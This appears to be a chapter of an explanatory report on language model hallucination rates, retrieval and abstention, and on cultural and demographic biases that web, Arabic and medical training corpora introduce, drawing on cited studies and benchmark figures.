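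A model with a low rate does not necessarily give the fewest wrong answers overall, because a model with a higher rate may answer more questions correctly and so have fewer left to get wrong. The firm also publishes a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Combining this score with the other published figures gives approximate results per 100 questions.

| Model and effort setting | Correct | Wrong | Partial or not attempted | Hallucination rate |
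|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79 | 12 | 9 | About 57% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has a higher hallucination rate than Claude Opus 5.5 but gives fewer wrong answers because it gets more questions right. GPT-6.2 Astra was second only to Fable in accuracy, so it must have answered about 65 to 79 of every 100 questions correctly. Its hallucination rate of 59% would then mean roughly 12 to 20 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 2 for Argon.

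Knowing a lot and admitting ignorance are therefore separate abilities. LFM3-1.7B, a far smaller model, had a rate of only 8%. Rates can also change quickly between releases. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) reports that the rate fell from 60% to 54% between these two OpenAI models, released a week apart, while accuracy rose by 8 points. The companies do not disclose enough about their training to show how much of any difference comes from the corpus. But a model trained on a broad corpus does not have to guess often, since Argon is a general model.

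Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced the test in November 2025, when all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. Version 1.1 removed questions that had become too easy and corrected ambiguous ones, so scores from the two versions are not directly comparable. The figures for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol come from before the change.

### How much does retrieval help?

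Retrieval can supply rare and recent facts that a model has not learned. For example, the model can take the dose of a new drug from the official guidance. Retrieval can also show users where an answer came from, which makes the answer easier to check.

Companies selling legal research tools made strong claims for this method. LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" legal citations, and Casetext spoke of "eliminating" hallucinations. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh and Surani (2024) tested such claims in what they describe as the first preregistered evaluation of these products, with the plan fixed before they collected results. They examined Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI from Thomson Reuters.

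Each tool hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. This was less often than GPT-4, so retrieval seems to have helped, but a lawyer would still have had to check every answer. The tools searched some of the best legal archives, so a focused and carefully edited collection evidently did not prevent false answers when a model had to find the right passages and interpret them. These percentages describe the 2024 products, which their makers have since changed.

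Models can give false answers even when they have the right document. In another part of their study, Kim and colleagues put published reports of 20 patients from Massachusetts General Hospital in the prompts of five general models, so the models did not need to search for anything. Seven annotators with medical training then marked errors in the answers. GPT-4o had a hallucination rate of 24.6% when putting events in order and 18.7% when interpreting laboratory results. OpenAI's o1 had a rate of 0.25% on both tasks.

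These figures depend heavily on what the annotators counted. One annotator marked a GPT-4o answer as a hallucination because it left out a gastric bypass operation that was important for the diagnosis, although an omission is not a false statement. Another objected to the handling of the patient's earlier visits, and a third said that findings appeared at the wrong point in the timeline. Agreement on the type of error was only 0.272 on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap between GPT-4o and o1 is large enough to suggest a real difference in how well models use a document they are given, but the exact rates are unreliable.

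Sources may also contradict each other. *HealthContradict* examines such conflicts in biomedical questions and notes that most work on medical retrieval has concentrated on finding relevant documents. Two documents relevant to a question about coffee and body weight can support opposite answers. The model then has to assess the quality of the evidence or report the disagreement. If it learned a third view during pretraining, it also has to choose between that view and the documents.

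A model needs some background knowledge to search well. Artificial Analysis gives the example of a software question that mentions "MCP", which the model should interpret as the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to other programs. Without that background, a model might search for "Multi Client Persistence" and find nothing useful. Pretraining on the field's text can supply this knowledge, so domain training and retrieval can be worth combining. In Kim and colleagues' tests, search clearly helped Gemini 2.0 Thinking but did less for DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini.

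### Training a model to abstain

A developer can also teach a model to decline to answer when it is likely to be wrong. One method is to ask the model many questions with known answers, identify those it repeatedly gets wrong, and fine-tune it to answer these with "I don't know". Another is to use reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to the scores its answers receive, and to score wrong answers lower than "I don't know".

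This can work because models have some information about their own uncertainty. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. If a model is perfectly calibrated, the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. The same paper cites a mathematical proof that no language model can be free of hallucination on all inputs. But the proof defines a hallucination as any mismatch with the true answer, including "I don't know", so it does not rule out a model that avoids false statements by declining to answer.

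Abstention doesn't help when a model has confidently learned something false. A model trained on planted vaccine misinformation may be as confident in it as in any true statement, and so answer instead of declining. The developer then needs cleaner training text or a reliable document that can override what the model learned. If the model never learned a fact, abstention works without any change to the corpus, but the user still has no answer. Retrieval can often provide one, and a model trained to abstain can decline when the search finds nothing.

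Kalai and colleagues want the most influential benchmarks to change their scoring so that developers are no longer at a disadvantage when they release a model that abstains. Artificial Analysis (2026) has partly done this by assigning 10% of its overall index to factual accuracy and 5% to avoiding hallucinations. A developer can therefore gain points by making a model guess less, but correct answers still carry more weight.

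Developers who adapt a model to a field should then retest whether it declines questions it cannot answer reliably. Continued pretraining on raw text weakened instruction-following in the German experiments, and it could plausibly make a model less likely to decline as well. Doll and colleagues did not evaluate refusals, and a multiple-choice exam cannot reveal the problem because correct guesses earn marks.

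How often a model should decline to answer depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. Per 100 questions, Claude Opus 5.5 attempted about 32 more complete answers than Gemini 4 Argon, and gave about 17 more correct answers and 15 more wrong ones. Someone looking for ideas to check later might want all the extra answers, but a pharmacist checking a dose would probably prefer the model that declined. Kim and colleagues describe a compromise called conformal prediction, in which a system returns a set of plausible answers with a statistical limit on how often the set will miss the right one. A doctor can then consider three possible diagnoses instead of getting only one or none.

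## Does web-scale text make models culturally biased?

A model's answers can be skewed without being false. If a model describes every bride in white and every breakfast as toast and coffee, its descriptions fit some people but not many others. Web corpora contain far more text from rich English-speaking countries than from elsewhere, and common filters widen the gap. Models' answers to surveys are also closest to those of people in rich Western countries. The evidence that the corpus causes cultural bias is stronger for names and dishes than for values. Training on local-language text helps only partly, because much of that text is about the West.

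### How a majority becomes a default

A model's output can be more uniform than its corpus. Suppose a corpus describes 80% of brides in white, 15% in red and 5% in other colours. Given no other details about a wedding, a well-trained model will assign white a probability of 0.8. Software that always chooses the most probable word will then put every bride in white. Many systems instead choose at random with a low temperature, a setting that gives probable words extra weight. At a temperature of 0.5, the software squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1, which raises white from 80% to 96%.

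Context should counteract this, just as it helps a model recognise medical text. If the prompt contains a cue that is 50 times more likely to appear in descriptions of red wedding dresses than in descriptions of other wedding dresses, such as the name of an Indian city, the probability of red rises from 15% to 90%. A model that describes a white dress when the prompt doesn't mention a country is reproducing the majority colour in its training text. If it still does so after a clear cue, it has learned too little about Indian weddings or fails to use what it has learned. Adding text about Indian weddings could fix the lack of knowledge long before red became the majority colour.

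### Who writes the web

The cultural skew in web text starts with whose writing it contains. Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) point out in *Which Humans?* that people outside Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies are less likely to use the internet, and that their writing is harder for AI companies to collect.

The sources that developers trust most also come from a narrow range of authors. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, review evidence that Wikipedia's editors are disproportionately male and urban, and that a few of them write most of the content. OpenWebText consists of pages that Reddit users linked to and voted for. In 2016, 71% of Reddit's users were men and 59% were aged 18 to 29. In OpenWebText, 1% of the websites supply 75% of the documents, and British and American news organisations are among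 the largest suppliers.

Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) published one of the first detailed audits of a web corpus, *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*. They examined the English part of C4, which comes from a single Common Crawl snapshot from April 2019, and located the servers of 175,000 random pages. The United States hosted 51.3% of them. For every 10,000 pages hosted there, about 340 were hosted in India, 10 in the Philippines, 6 in Pakistan and 3 in Nigeria, although each of these countries has tens of millions of English speakers. A Nigerian newspaper may rent servers in the United States, so these figures probably understate how much Nigerians wrote. But hosting is unlikely to fully explain such large differences.

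### What the filters remove

C4's developers deleted every page that contained any word from a list of "bad" words, mostly sexual terms and slurs. The list was originally used to keep obscene suggestions out of a search engine's autocomplete. Dodge and colleagues compared the corpus before and after this filtering, using a classifier that estimates a text's dialect from patterns in 60 million tweets. The filtering removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English.

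Much of the deleted text was not obscene. When Dodge and colleagues grouped 100,000 deleted documents by content, only 31% fell into largely sexual groups. Other groups covered medicine, law and politics. The word list was most likely to remove pages that mentioned a sexual orientation, including discussions of same-sex marriage. It removed 8% of the documents but 21% of the tokens, presumably because longer documents are more likely to contain a listed word.

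Later developers relied more on quality classifiers. Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt GPT-3's classifier, which used Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit as its reference set. They applied it to 910,000 articles from newspapers at 1,410 American high schools, because a school's postcode links its pupils' writing to data on local income and education.

The classifier gave higher scores to articles from larger schools in richer, better-educated and more urban areas. A doubling of local house prices raises the average score by only 1 point out of 100, as does a rise of 17 percentage points in the share of adults with a degree, but the differences add up. According to the paper's estimates, articles from a school in an entirely urban county would score about 12 points higher than those from a school in an entirely rural one if the urban school had four times as many pupils, houses around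 it cost four times as much, and 60% of local adults had degrees instead of 20%. All the factors together explain only 14% of the variation between schools, so the classifier is a poor guide to any one school's wealth.

Topic and style had larger effects. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and using "I" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points. Some of the difference between schools may therefore reflect what pupils write about. The scores did not track accuracy, since Gururangan and colleagues found no significant difference in scores between articles from reliable and unreliable news sources.

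### Have newer corpora improved?

*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) measured African American English in 12 open corpora with the same kind of dialect classifier. The table shows some of the results.

| Corpus | Filtering | Documents in African American English per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 | Light | 180 |
| C4 without the word list | Rules | 110 |
| C4 | Rules and the word list | 70 |
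| FineWeb | Rules | 30 |
| DCLM-Baseline | Rules and a quality classifier | 10 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Rules and an educational classifier | 0.9 |

The figures for RedPajama-v2, FineWeb and DCLM-Baseline come from samples, and the margin of error for RedPajama-v2 is half the estimate, but the overall pattern is clear. Choosing pages for educational value cut the share of African American English in FineWeb roughly thirtyfold. A classifier that raises scores on general benchmarks can therefore make a corpus less representative. Deas and colleagues suspect that the benchmarks encourage this, because exam questions and video captions rarely contain African American English.

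They also tested 16 modern filters on equal numbers of web pages in African American English and mainstream White English. Thirteen gave African American English lower scores. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia in their reference sets, so a formal reference set does not always produce this result.

The remaining text is often a poor sample of how people speak. Three native speakers trained in linguistics checked documents that the classifier had selected from C4, and found no features of the dialect in more than half. Many of these were lists of search terms or rappers' names. The true share may therefore be even lower, although the classifier may also miss some text because it was trained on tweets. The speakers judged that 51% of the documents with dialect features were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Some came from companies imitating the dialect on social media. About 12%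 of all the documents selected from C4 shared long phrases with hip hop lyrics.

Better filters could not fully solve this problem. Most of the 16 filters scored transcripts of real conversations above lyrics and tweets, but few such transcripts are online. Deas and colleagues suggest that the choice of sources may matter more than filtering. The table supports this, since African American English was already rare in C4 before the word list removed any.

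Web corpora now cover many more languages. FineWeb2 applies the FineWeb method to over a thousand, according to *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (2026), an audit of FineWeb2's Slovak section. Software first identifies each page's language, but it can confuse closely related languages such as Czech and Slovak, so a page's language label may be wrong.

In *FineWeb-CLaR*, Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) examined all 30.9 billion documents in FineWeb and FineWeb2. They used web addresses to assign a country to 26% of the documents, then sorted samples by cultural topic. All 266 combinations of region and topic they checked had at least 50 documents, but the amounts differed by a factor of more than 100. Britain had 1.33 billion documents in English, while Malawi had 546 in Chichewa, one of its main languages. In over a third of the language–country pairs they studied, more than half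 of the documents came from a single website, which might be a machine-translated content farm.

These counts are rough. Britain appears to be the largest source of English, presumably because many American sites use ".com", which does not identify a country. The topic labels matched human judgements only 22% of the time, although the finding that every combination had some text still held in 1,000 simulations of such errors. The audit is good evidence that very large corpora contain some text from almost everywhere, but 50 documents may be far too few for a model to learn from.

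### Whose survey answers do models give?

Atari and colleagues gave an OpenAI GPT model the World Values Survey, which asks people about religion, family, politics and trust. They collected 1,000 answers to each question and compared the averages with those of 94,278 people in 65 countries. For each country, they calculated how strongly the model's answers correlated with the population's across 262 survey variables.

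They then compared these similarities with each country's cultural distance from the United States, an existing measure of how much its people's values differ from Americans'. Across the 49 countries with data, the correlation was −0.70, so the more a country's culture differed from American culture, the less the model tended to resemble its people. The model's answers were closest to those of the United States and Uruguay, and furthest from those of countries such as Ethiopia and Pakistan.

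Resemblance to the model correlated even more strongly with income per person, at 0.85, so the bias may be towards rich countries as much as Western ones. The model also differed from every population in some respects, so its closest match was not necessarily a good one.

In another test, the model had to pick the two most closely related words from a set of three, such as "shampoo", "hair" and "beard". People in WEIRD societies tend to pair words by category (hair and beard), while pairing by use (hair and shampoo) is more common elsewhere. Over 1,100 runs with 20 such sets, the model's answers were most like those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. Nearly all the human participants took the test on a website, so they may not represent their countries well.

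Atari and colleagues think training data is the most likely cause, but they did not vary the data. OpenAI had also trained the model on human feedback and trained it to avoid harmful answers, and both could change its answers about religion or divorce. Comparing the same model before and after this training would help separate the effects.

Newer models have a similar tendency, though their answers vary widely. *The Economist* gave 25 leading models the World Values Survey in 2026, and the investor Tunguz reports that most favoured self-expression over meeting basic needs collectively. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Flash scored close together at the self-expression end, so a developer's country does not determine its model's answers. Most developers draw on the same web, so this variation suggests that their selection of text or their later training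 also matters.

### One test item, step by step

A survey asks for opinions, whereas Naous, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Having Beer after Prayer?*, tested what models expect in ordinary Arabic sentences. They took sentences from social media posts and replaced a name, dish or other cultural item with a blank. In one, the writer boasts about their Arab cooking and says what they made today. The test works as follows:

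1. The researchers draw up lists of Arab dishes and Western dishes, all written in Arabic.
2. The model gives a probability for each dish as the missing item. If the vocabulary splits a name into several pieces, the software averages over them.
3. The software compares every Western dish with every Arab one and counts the pairs in which the Western dish is more probable.
4. It divides the count by the number of pairs, then averages the result over all the sentences.

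For N Arab items aᵢ, M Western items bⱼ and a sentence t, the score is

CBS = (1 / NM) Σᵢ Σⱼ 1[P(bⱼ | t) > P(aᵢ | t)]

where the final term is 1 if the Western item is more probable and 0 if it is not. Suppose that three Arab dishes have probabilities of 0.004, 0.002 and 0.0005, and two Western dishes have 0.003 and 0.001. The more probable Western dish beats two of the Arab ones and the other beats one. That makes three of the six pairs, for a score of 50%.

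Because the sentence mentions Arab cooking, a model that used the cue well would score close to 0%. The models mostly scored between 40% and 60%, close to the 50% expected from a model that ignored culture. This is better evidence that they ignored the cue than that they strongly preferred Western food. The scores were about as high for sentences with no reference to Arab culture, which also suggests that the cue had little effect.

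Other tests showed a clearer bias. Several models used the word "poor" more often in stories about characters with Arab names than in stories about characters with Western names, and many of the Arab characters came from poor and modest families. Most models also recognised Western place names better than Arab ones in Arabic sentences, by up to 20 F1 points.

### Tracing the defaults to the corpus

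The best evidence that the corpus matters comes from models with public training data. In *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, Li, Goel and colleagues (2024) asked OLMo-7B to write about food and clothing in 110 cultures, then searched its pretraining data for the items it named. The model named more items that it had memorised in connection with a culture when that culture appeared often in the data, and it named no such items for some rare cultures. It also named extremely common items whatever culture the prompt mentioned, as we would expect from the wedding example when the model knows too little about a culture. Li and colleagues studied one model and did not retrain it on different data, so they found an association but did not directly test its cause.

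Frequency is only part of the explanation, however. Naous and Xu (2025) built a larger test, with 58,086 items in both Arabic and English, in *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*. A model had to read a passage and pick out the place, person or dish in it. The table shows the percentage that Llama 3.3, a general model with 70 billion parameters, got right.

| Type of item | Arab items, in Arabic | Western items, in Arabic | Arab items, in English | Western items, in English |
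|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 80.7 | 95.6 | 98.6 | 99.9 |
| Women's names | 63.4 | 77.4 | 99.9 | 99.1 |
| Sports clubs | 68.6 | 79.0 | 92.8 | 96.0 |
| Dishes | 84.1 | 84.7 | 95.8 | 98.2 |
| Drinks | 82.7 | 78.2 | 99.1 | 97.7 |

The gap for places was 15 points in Arabic and about 1 point in English, even though the passages were translations of each other. Llama evidently had the information it needed to recognise the Arab places, but often failed to do so in Arabic.

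Part of this comes from the Arabic language. The name of the dish makloube is also the Arabic word for "flipped", and many Arab place names are everyday words too, whereas Western names written in Arabic letters usually have no other meaning. The largest models got about 90% of common Arab place names right when the name had a single meaning, but barely 70% when it was also an ordinary word.

Naous and Xu counted how often each item appeared in mC4, a multilingual web corpus, because the models' own training data is not public. Accuracy was generally best for items with roughly 1,000 to 100,000 mentions. It was lower for rare items and for those with over a million mentions, many of which are also everyday words. Text in other languages that use the Arabic script added to the confusion. For example, Ouezzane, a Moroccan town, is spelled the same way as the Persian word for "weight".

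The vocabulary can make this worse. Models did worst on ambiguous names that were single tokens, because the same token then represents both the name and the ordinary word. ARBERT, an encoder trained only on Arabic, has 93,000 Arabic tokens and showed the problem most clearly. Keeping "naloxone" whole helps a medical model because the word has one meaning, but a larger Arabic vocabulary can make a name harder to distinguish from a common word.

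These results better explain why models fail to recognise Arab items than why they might prefer Western ones. The fill-in-the-blank test gives some evidence about preference. Naous and Xu found that models fitted Arab contexts better in English than in Arabic, with scores of 15% to 30% for names and places. The models still did poorly on food and drink in both languages, so ambiguity in Arabic cannot be the only cause.

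### Do local-language corpora help?

Naous and colleagues found that several models trained only on Arabic, including AraBERT and ARBERT, still had high scores for Western bias, which suggests that English web text is not the only cause. Most multilingual models scored higher, so training only on Arabic seems to help somewhat.

To see why the bias remained, the researchers trained a simple model on each of six Arabic corpora. It predicts a word from the previous three by counting how often each sequence occurs, so its behaviour closely reflects the text. The model trained on Arabic Wikipedia had the most Western bias, followed by those trained on international news and a web crawl. Those trained on local news and tweets had the least. Many Arabic Wikipedia articles are about Western subjects, and much of the Arabic web may be machine translation from English. A developer who wants a less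 Western model therefore has to consider what the text is about and who wrote it, as well as its language.

Text from a particular culture can carry that culture's prejudices. *An Analysis of Social Biases Present in BERT Variants Across Multiple Languages* (BehnamGhader, 2022) found religious and ethnic biases in models trained separately on English, Greek and Persian. It suggests that the higher bias scores outside English might come from text that users posted online. Tweets, which made the simple Arabic model less Western, could make another model more biased against a local minority. The study also concludes that bias tests depend heavily on the language, so a higher score in Persian does not establish that the Persian model is more biased.

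The Arabic-only and multilingual models differ in size, design and training data, so comparing them does not show how much a regional corpus alone would help. The newer tests include AceGPT, which its developers adapted from Llama by training it further on Arabic text, but the Llama model tested beside it is a later version. A fair comparison would continue training separate copies of one model on local news, translated web pages and general text, with the same number of tokens for each. It would test values and everyday behaviour as well as the recognition of names.

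### What breadth and later training can change

Advocates of broad corpora reply that a narrow corpus might contain no text from many communities, and results from FineWeb support this. When Al Ghussin and colleagues used only a sample of its English documents, the whole Caribbean seemed to be missing. When they used the full collection, the amount of English text from the affected regions increased about fiftyfold and the gaps disappeared. A developer who cuts a general corpus down to a small, clean sample may therefore lose whole regions without noticing.

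A larger corpus can partly make up for a dialect's low share of the text. Deas and colleagues' classifier marked about 3.1 million documents in Dolma as African American English, compared with 281,000 in C4. Their share is only slightly higher in Dolma, at 0.12% compared with 0.07%, but Dolma can provide eleven times as many training examples, which should help a model understand users who write in the dialect. A larger corpus with the same proportions would not change which dialect or culture the model defaults to when the prompt gives no cue.

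Users can supply a cultural cue in the prompt. In the Arabic fill-in-the-blank test, putting a few examples of Arab names or dishes before the sentence reduced Western bias in most models, but adding only a tag with the word "Arab" had little effect. The examples probably work better because they show the model what kind of item should come next. However, users have to know that the examples are needed.

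Changing the language of the question is less reliable. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) asked a multilingual model for moral judgements in several languages and compared its answers with national surveys. The answers varied with the language, but the differences between them did not match the moral differences between countries. The answers still matched the surveys best for WEIRD countries. Asking a question in Arabic may therefore change the answer without producing the one most Egyptians or Moroccans would give.

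The evidence on later training is weaker. Preference training sharply reduced toxicity in the 4chan experiment, so it can change how a model uses its pretraining text. But cultural defaults are harder to define as a training target. Naous and colleagues point out that an Arabic speaker living abroad may want a model that follows the culture around them. The right behaviour is fairly clear when a prompt mentions Arab cooking, but when it only asks in Arabic what to cook tonight, the developer has to choose a default or have the model ask the user.

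## What biases do specialist corpora have?

A corpus of only medical journals leaves out the web's blogs and product pages, but it reflects the choices of research funders, trial organisers and editors. Hospital notes and court opinions are also selective, because they describe only people who reached a hospital or a courtroom. Medical models trained on such text treat patient groups differently, although few studies establish whether they do so more than general models.

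### How text gets into a medical corpus

Researchers mostly write about what they are funded to study. The World Health Organization classes river blindness and some other infections as neglected tropical diseases, partly because they attract little research money for the number of people they affect. A corpus of journal articles therefore contains less about these diseases than the number of patients would justify.

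Trial participants are also a selected group. *A Women's Health Benchmark for Large Language Models* (2025) cites a finding by Burgess and colleagues that women were significantly under-represented in randomised trials of cardiovascular treatments. An abstract can report such a trial accurately without mentioning that most participants were men, and a model trained on it may apply the result equally to everyone. In *Africa Health Check*, Nimo, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested medical models on African herbal medicine. They note that language models used in healthcare often leave out indigenous medicine and regional treatments.

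Publication also introduces bias, because journals have tended to prefer positive results. Suppose researchers run 100 trials of useless drugs, and 5 of the trials wrongly report a benefit. If journals publish all 5 but only a fifth of the 95 correct negative results, 5 of the 24 published trials (21%) will report a benefit. Even if the published abstracts are all honest, a model trained on them would learn that trials of such drugs report a benefit about four times as often as they really do.

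Full-text articles are subject to a further selection bias. Gu and colleagues note that funding policy influences which articles enter PubMed Central, so its contents differ from PubMed as a whole. For example, some funders require the researchers they support to deposit their articles there. PubMedBERT's main corpus largely avoided this bias because it consisted of abstracts, but abstracts usually omit details such as the full description of a trial's participants.

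A developer's legal and language requirements can narrow the corpus again. *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (Maslenkova, Christophe and colleagues, 2025) describes HC4, a medical corpus of 89 billion tokens, limited to English text and to articles whose licences allow commercial use. Clinical guidelines make up about 30 million tokens, or 0.03% of the total, so HC4 contains far more text about research findings than about recommended care.

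### Hospital notes and patient groups

A hospital's notes describe real patients, but only those it treated. *Hurtful Words* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2020) continued pretraining SciBERT on about 2 million notes from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive care patients at one Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012.

They tested the resulting encoder on 57 yes-or-no predictions. One was whether a patient would die in hospital. The other 56 came from 28 questions about diagnoses, each tested once with all of a patient's notes and once with only the first suitable note. They froze the encoder and trained a separate classifier on its output, the patient's age and scores for the severity of the illness.

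Their main measure of unfairness was the recall gap:

TP₁ / (TP₁ + FN₁) − TP₂ / (TP₂ + FN₂)

TP is the number of patients in a group with the condition whom the model identified, and FN is the number it missed. If the model finds 80 of 100 men with heart failure and 70 of 100 women, the gap is 10 percentage points. The researchers resampled the test patients 1,000 times and counted a gap as significant if its 95% interval excluded zero.

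| Group | Compared with | Tasks with a significant recall gap, out of 57 | Tasks in which the group did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | Women | 13 | 8 |
| English speakers | Speakers of other languages | 7 | 2 |
| White patients | Other ethnic groups | 4 | 3 |
| Black patients | Other ethnic groups | 5 | 1 |
| Hispanic patients | Other ethnic groups | 7 | 0 |
| Asian patients | Other ethnic groups | 8 | 5 |
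| Medicare patients | Other insurance | 33 | 28 |
| Medicaid patients | Other insurance | 20 | 4 |
| Privately insured patients | Other insurance | 15 | 1 |

With 57 tasks and 95% intervals, chance alone would produce about three significant gaps between two equally well-served groups, and more for ethnicity and insurance, because Zhang and colleagues compared each group with whichever other group differed from it most. The four gaps for White patients and five for Black patients are therefore weak evidence when taken separately. The result for Hispanic patients is more convincing because all seven gaps are in the same direction. The researchers also report that many of the gaps in ethnicity and insurance remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

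A model can have high recall simply because it predicts illness more readily. In most tasks where the groups differed, the model predicted conditions more often for Medicare patients than for others, and it also gave them more false alarms. Medicare mainly covers people over 65, who tend to have more illnesses, so age may explain much of the insurance gap. The pattern was reversed for Hispanic patients, who had fewer false alarms and more missed illness. The gap between men and women is harder to explain by how readily the model predicts illness, because men had higher recall in 8 of 13 tasks with a gap and fewer false alarms in 16 of the 20 tasks where false alarms differed significantly.

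These tests do not show that pretraining on the notes caused the gaps. The classifier also learned from MIMIC patients, 81% of whom were White in the mortality task, and the correct answers came from billing codes, which may also be biased. Zhang and colleagues did not try to separate these causes.

A fill-in-the-blank test was used to compare the encoder, SciBERT, before and after training on the notes. It measures how much mentioning a condition such as hypertension raises or lowers the model's probability of a word for a man or a woman. The scores differed significantly between the sexes for two of eight topics before this training and for seven after it. For hypertension, the scores were nearly equal before the training, at 0.41 for men and 0.44 for women. Afterwards, they were 0.44 and −0.40. Hypertension is about equally common in men and women, but 56% of the patients with it in the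 notes were men.

However, the model did not simply copy the proportions in the notes. Training on the notes changed its preference on mental illness from women to men, even though women made up 52% of the patients with mental illness.

Scientific papers can also contain racial stereotypes. Zhang and colleagues gave SciBERT, a model trained on scientific papers, a sentence about a patient who became violent and had it fill in where staff sent the patient. It chose "hospital" for a White patient and "prison" for a Black one. SciBERT started from random parameters, so it could not have inherited this association from a general model. But one sentence is not enough to tell how often the model would make such a distinction.

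### Which groups a corpus links to a disease

*Cross-Care* (Chen, Gallifant and colleagues, 2024) examined the same kind of association in a broad corpus, the Pile. It counted how often the names of 89 diseases appeared within 250 tokens of words for six racial or ethnic groups and three gender groups. Among the racial or ethnic groups, White people were mentioned most often near 87 of the diseases, and Indigenous people and Pacific Islanders were consistently mentioned least often. Among the gender groups, men were mentioned most often near 59 of the diseases.

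The researchers then measured the likelihood that various models assigned to sentences such as "Arthritis patients are usually Hispanic in America", using ten wordings. For each disease, they ranked the groups by each model's scores and compared the ranking with official US prevalence figures. Consistent figures existed for only 15 of the 89 diseases, a sign that health researchers record disease by ethnic group unevenly.

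They compared rankings with Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

A Kendall's τ of 1 means two rankings are identical, and 0 means they have no relationship. Five groups form ten pairs, so if two rankings agree on six pairs and disagree on four, τ is 0.2. For models trained only on the Pile, τ between their rankings and real prevalence was close to zero. Their rankings usually matched the counts in the corpus better, especially for gender, but the ethnic group ranked as most affected often differed between the models and the corpus. Larger models' rankings matched the gender counts less closely than those of smaller models.

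This comparison has two weaknesses. The software could not distinguish "white" in "white patients" from "white" in "white blood cells", which must have inflated some counts. Prevalence is also a rate per person, while the number of mentions depends partly on a group's size. Suppose one group makes up 60% of a population and has a disease rate of 10%, and another makes up 1% and has a rate of 20%. The larger group has 30 times as many patients, so an accurate corpus might mention it far more often. A model that describes patients as "usually" members of the larger group would also be right, even though its ranking would count as wrong in the test.

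Further training did not bring the models closer to the prevalence figures. The team tested versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen with instruction or preference training, and some with continued pretraining on medical text. No model had a τ above 0.35. Meditron, a version of Llama 2 further pretrained on medical text, ranked ethnic groups noticeably differently from its base model, but no more accurately. Rankings also varied with the language of the sentence. Qwen models most often ranked Asian people first in English and Chinese, but Black people first in Spanish and French.

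### Medical models compared with general ones

Demographic bias is common in general models as well. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reviews earlier audits, including one in which accuracy differed by 3 to 19 percentage points between demographic groups across twelve models.

Maslenkova and colleagues came closest to isolating what a medical corpus adds. They trained three types of small model from scratch on HC4 and on two general web corpora, FineWeb and SlimPajama, using 89 billion tokens each time. The nine models had 124 to 179 million parameters. The team then took exam cases about patients in pain and wrote several versions of each, identical except for the patient's ethnicity, sex or age. They measured how likely each model was to name particular drugs, compared with a version that gave no such detail. The score for a group is

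NBPS = M_over − M_under

where M_over is the number of drugs that the model was significantly more likely to name for that group, and M_under the number it was significantly less likely to name.

Both kinds of corpus produced biased models, but the biases often ran in opposite directions. The medical models tended to over-prescribe pain relief to Black and Asian patients, while the web-trained models tended to under-prescribe it. For elderly patients, the medical models named opioids less often and the web-trained models named pain relief more often. The model's design also mattered, since of the three models trained on HC4, only the GPT-2 one under-prescribed opioids to women.

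The score counts drugs, so a tiny but consistent difference in probability affects it as much as a large one. Some differences by age may also be medically justified, because opioids carry extra risks for older people. The models are also too small to advise a doctor. The experiment is still good evidence that replacing web text with medical text changes a model's biases without removing them.

A developer who relied on a general bias test would have missed HC4's differences in prescribing. When models trained on HC4 continued Wikipedia sentences about people, they produced more neutral text about ethnic groups than the Wikipedia originals, and showed no significant change in tone for men or women.

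Studies of larger models have looser controls. In *Investigating Gender Stereotypes in Large Language Models via Social Determinants of Health*, Ngo, Bazoge and colleagues (2026) removed grammatical clues to the patient's sex from 958 French patient records. They then asked models to guess the sex from details such as occupation, marital status and alcohol use, on a scale from 1 (confidently female) to 7 (confidently male). Most models associated manual workers with men and homemakers with women. Three medical models leaned the same way as the general models they resembled, but slightly more strongly.

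One of the three models, HuatuoGPT, is derived from the general Qwen model in the study. The other two are derived from Llama 3, but the researchers compared them with the later Llama 3.3, so some of the difference may come from Llama's own development. A guess based on occupation can also be statistically reasonable, but it becomes dangerous when it overrides the patient's record. Ngo and colleagues give the example of a model that suggested menstrual problems for a patient recorded as male.

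Two other comparisons are less informative. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested how stable six models' answers were when details of a case changed, including the patient's demographic group. The most and least stable were both medical models. MedGemma 27B changed 16% of its answers and OpenBioLLM 8B changed 59%. The results do not include the base model of either. *AfriMed-QA* (2024) collected 15,000 questions from over 60 medical schools in 16 African countries, and biomedical models did worse on them than general ones. The models' size and age may explain this just as well as their training text.

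### Abstracts and clinical notes

A corpus can also be biased towards one kind of writing within a profession. A journal might describe "a 27-year-old man with chest pain" where a doctor in a hurry would write "27 yo M p/w CP". ClinicalBERT's low score on tests drawn from abstracts and the medical models' losses on clinical notes suggest that training on one kind of text may prepare a model poorly for the other.

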